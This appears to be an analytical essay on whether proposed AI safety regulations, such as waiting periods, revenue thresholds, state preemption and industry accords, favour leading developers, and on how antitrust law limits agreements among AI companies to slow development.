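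The waiting period could favour either the leader or its rivals, depending on which models it covers. By the earlier estimate, a 90-day wait delays a developer by about 12 days per new model. If the rule applied only to models that advance the frontier, the leader would lose 12 days of its three-month lead each time while its rivals kept working. If it applied to every model above a computing threshold, it would protect the public from more models, but all developers would lose about the same time and the leader would stay ahead.

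The fifth principle, which lets the government stop training when safeguards fall behind, would favour whichever developer has the best safeguards. A rival with equally capable models but weaker safety research would have to stop sooner. The effect on an open-weight developer would depend mainly on whether safeguards have to keep working after release, when the developer no longer controls the copies.

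The effects of a power to block models also depend on who holds it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who thinks Amodei worries about controlling AI but forgets that the regulator needs controlling too. Le Pogam also expects incumbents with plenty of lawyers to write the rules and shut others out. Amodei had partly answered the first complaint in June by asking for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The second is harder to dismiss, because officials will need technical advice and the leading firms employ many of the people who can give it.

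OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September 2026, but its November declaration on superintelligence is too vague for anyone to estimate its cost. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence. A ban would be most costly for the companies closest to building it. Amodei opposes one, saying that authoritarian states must not build it first and that companies can build AI safely. He may be sincere, but the rules he supports would let Anthropic stay in its main business.

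### Promises without a law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, has no legal force. The companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord doesn't directly impose costs on smaller developers, but it could help the signatories avoid a stricter law, as in models where industries adopt voluntary measures to head off regulation. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the executives who met Trump as endorsing a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight.

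Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge describe a similar strategy in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). They argue that companies can use safety practices such as model evaluations and content filters to steer lawmakers towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. On this view, talk of safety can help a company avoid regulation as well as obtain it. The practices may still protect people, so a company's use of them doesn't show why it adopted them.

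Amodei welcomed the accord but also wants a law, because a single company that abandons its promises could put the public at risk. Citing the accord as a reason to reject legislation would be better evidence of the strategy Yew and Judge describe than signing it.

AI firms have also struggled to agree on a self-regulatory body. Work on a proposed self-regulator reportedly stopped in August 2026 after calls from rival chief executives. Its opponents may have feared that a competitor would control it, or they may have wanted less supervision. Either way, a reluctant member can easily stop a body that needs its members' consent.

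### How the capture charge developed

Accusations of regulatory capture became common in May 2023, when Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. He said the rules shouldn't slow down small start-ups. A month later Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act that would have affected its own products. The company had argued in 2022 that a general-purpose model like GPT-3 wasn't in itself a high-risk system.

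Critics thought OpenAI wanted strict rules for newcomers and light ones for itself. Altman could reply that he wanted licences for systems far more powerful than GPT-3. But OpenAI was asking for a future burden in one place while resisting an immediate one in another, and its response to the immediate one is better evidence of what it was willing to accept.

California's SB 1047 divided the leading firms in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, and it required their developers to have safety plans, a way to shut the models down and yearly outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic first asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before a disaster, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom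 vetoed the bill.

If the bill had clearly favoured incumbents, more of them would probably have supported it. Anthropic could still have gained an advantage, since it might have found the bill easier to comply with than its rivals did. The changes Anthropic requested made the bill less burdensome for every developer, including itself, but also weakened the state's ability to prevent harm.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favour and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The pacing essays revived the charge in September 2026, when The American Conservative called Amodei's plan a cartel.

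Those who accuse AI firms of seeking regulatory capture often have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors whose warnings about capture serve their own businesses. A developer of open-weight models or an investor in start-ups gains from weak rules, just as an incumbent may gain from strict ones.

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most didn't think American AI policy had already been captured, though many worried about the industry's influence. Experts described companies shaping which issues policymakers discuss in 15 of the interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. They also described attempts to weaken Europe's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its computing thresholds. The sample is small, and the interviews took place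 before the laws and proposals discussed here.

Those attempts show that a high threshold can benefit incumbents as well as small firms. An incumbent that gets the threshold raised above its own models escapes the rule along with the start-ups. The industry's political spending is also split. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a fund of more than $100 million, launched in 2025, that opposes strict state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

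### Whether the exemption protects start-ups

Amodei's reply to Sacks is correct about the present laws, but a successful start-up may not stay exempt for long. If a frontier developer had revenue of $60 million in 2026 and tripled it every year, it would earn $540 million in 2028 and so become a large developer in January 2029. Illinois would require it to hire an auditor about three months later. If its revenue only doubled each year, it would become a large developer in 2031. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew even faster, from about $100 million to about $1 billion during 2024.

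Crossing the threshold would do such a company little harm under the present laws. If compliance staff cost $5 million and an audit $2 million, the $7 million total would be 1.3% of its 2028 revenue. By the time it had to pay, revenue would be on track to reach $1.62 billion, and the cost would be 0.4% of that. A company that keeps 45 cents of each extra dollar of sales would have to sell another $16 million to cover the cost.

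The same threshold would be much more harmful if it triggered heavier duties. If crossing it required an evaluation programme costing $200 million, a firm with revenue of $500 million would need another $444 million in sales to make up the cost, nearly doubling its revenue. It might sell itself to a leading firm instead. Congress could avoid this by increasing the required spending gradually as revenue grows.

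An exempt firm could also lose business to audited competitors, much as small web suppliers did after Europe's privacy law took effect. A start-up could buy an audit voluntarily, and many that can afford to train a frontier model could afford a $2 million audit.

Amodei's reply is therefore a good defence of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. It doesn't automatically apply to his own proposals, which would need a revenue threshold, a gradual increase in duties or public funding to protect smaller firms equally well.

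### State laws, liability and a hostile government

Amodei also opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law prevents states from making their own. In June 2025 he called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules "far too blunt", according to Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation*. He now wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. A company hoping to replace strict state laws with a weak federal one would ask for broad preemption.

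But keeping state laws doesn't necessarily help small firms. Suppose ten states pass different laws and each costs a developer $1 million a year to follow. The $10 million total would be 2% of revenue for a firm just above the threshold and 0.015% for Anthropic. An incumbent trying to raise rivals' costs might welcome this patchwork. So Amodei's position is evidence that he isn't trying to escape strict state rules, but not that he would spare his rivals these costs.

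States can reduce the duplication without giving up their power to go further. Illinois will let a developer comply by following a federal law, if that law is at least roughly as strict and requires independent audits. New York has a narrower clause for incident reporting. thezvi would accept federal preemption on matters such as deepfakes and content labels, but not on frontier safety.

Amodei's support for existing liability is a stronger reply, since liability can cost a leader far more than a small rival. But he wants companies to pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided by fault, whereas a stricter law could make them pay for any harm their models caused. Still, his position compares well with the Illinois bill, which would shield developers that publish a protocol.

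Anthropic's defenders can also point out that the Pentagon blacklisted the company in February 2026 and that the Commerce Department issued a directive against it in June. These actions make it hard to believe that Anthropic controls the present administration.

Anthropic's disputes with the administration don't settle whether it could benefit from a law. A company can be at odds with the White House and still persuade state legislators, and Anthropic supported three state laws that passed. A statute can also last for decades, long after the current officials have left. But four months after the Pentagon punished his company, Amodei proposed giving the government power to block models. That is more telling, because an opportunist who expected to control the regulator would have had good reason to wait for a friendlier one.

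### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Antitrust law is one obstacle to an agreement among leading developers to slow down, even if they all think the race is too fast. It limits agreements between competitors because such agreements can enrich the companies at their customers' expense.

Suppose two developers each expect to keep $20 billion next year before any spending on a new model, which costs $5 billion to train. If only one trains a new model, that developer takes $8 billion from the other.

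| Choice | First developer keeps | Second developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trains a new model | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Only the first trains one | $23 billion | $12 billion |
| Both train one | $15 billion | $15 billion |

Each firm does better by training a new model whatever the other does, so both train and keep $15 billion. An agreement not to train would earn each of them an extra $5 billion and leave customers with older models. Two opportunistic firms would therefore sign it. The same agreement might also prevent a catastrophe, but a court can't infer that from the firms' support for it.

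In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous, and left such decisions to Congress. AI developers who agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

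Two cases against carmakers show the legal risk of agreeing to hold back technology. In 1969 the US government sued the main American manufacturers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In both cases the alleged agreement slowed a technology that would have protected the public. An agreement among AI companies to pace development would have a better justification, because their technology might harm the public, but they would still be agreeing to withhold improvements from customers.

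A company that slows down by itself doesn't have this antitrust problem, because there is no agreement. For example, Anthropic could delay its training by six weeks, and OpenAI could decide to copy Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. A chief executive who offered to pause if a named rival paused too would take a greater risk, since regulators can treat an invitation to collude as illegal even if the rival refuses. Sharing safety research and testing methods is less legally risky than agreeing on release dates.

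The Sherman Act treats campaigning for a law differently. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had campaigned together for laws that would hurt truckers. The Supreme Court held that the Act didn't forbid this, even if the railways wanted to destroy their competitors, because people have a right to petition the government and officials need to hear from those a law would affect. Any resulting restraint on competition would also come from elected representatives rather than a private deal.

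This protection doesn't cover sham petitions meant to harass a competitor, such as baseless lawsuits, or restraints of trade meant to pressure the government. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised the lawyers' pay, which it did. By the same reasoning, AI companies may jointly ask Congress for a speed limit, but an agreement to stop releasing models until Congress acts could be illegal.

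The protection also covers self-serving requests, so a lawful campaign for an AI bill can still be an attempt at regulatory capture. The campaign's legality doesn't make the bill good.

A self-regulator that did more than advise could face antitrust suits. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies had packed a meeting of a private standards body to keep plastic electrical conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court denied them the antitrust immunity given to those who petition the government, even though many governments routinely adopted the code. If leading AI developers ran a body that could refuse approval to a newcomer's model, they would risk a similar case.

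The government can make cooperation safer. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, though customers or competitors could still sue. Congress can grant an exemption, or impose the delay itself so that the companies need no agreement. An exemption would be less likely to create a cartel if it covered only named safety measures, expired on a fixed date and required officials to attend the meetings. It should also let smaller developers take part and forbid any discussion of prices or customers.
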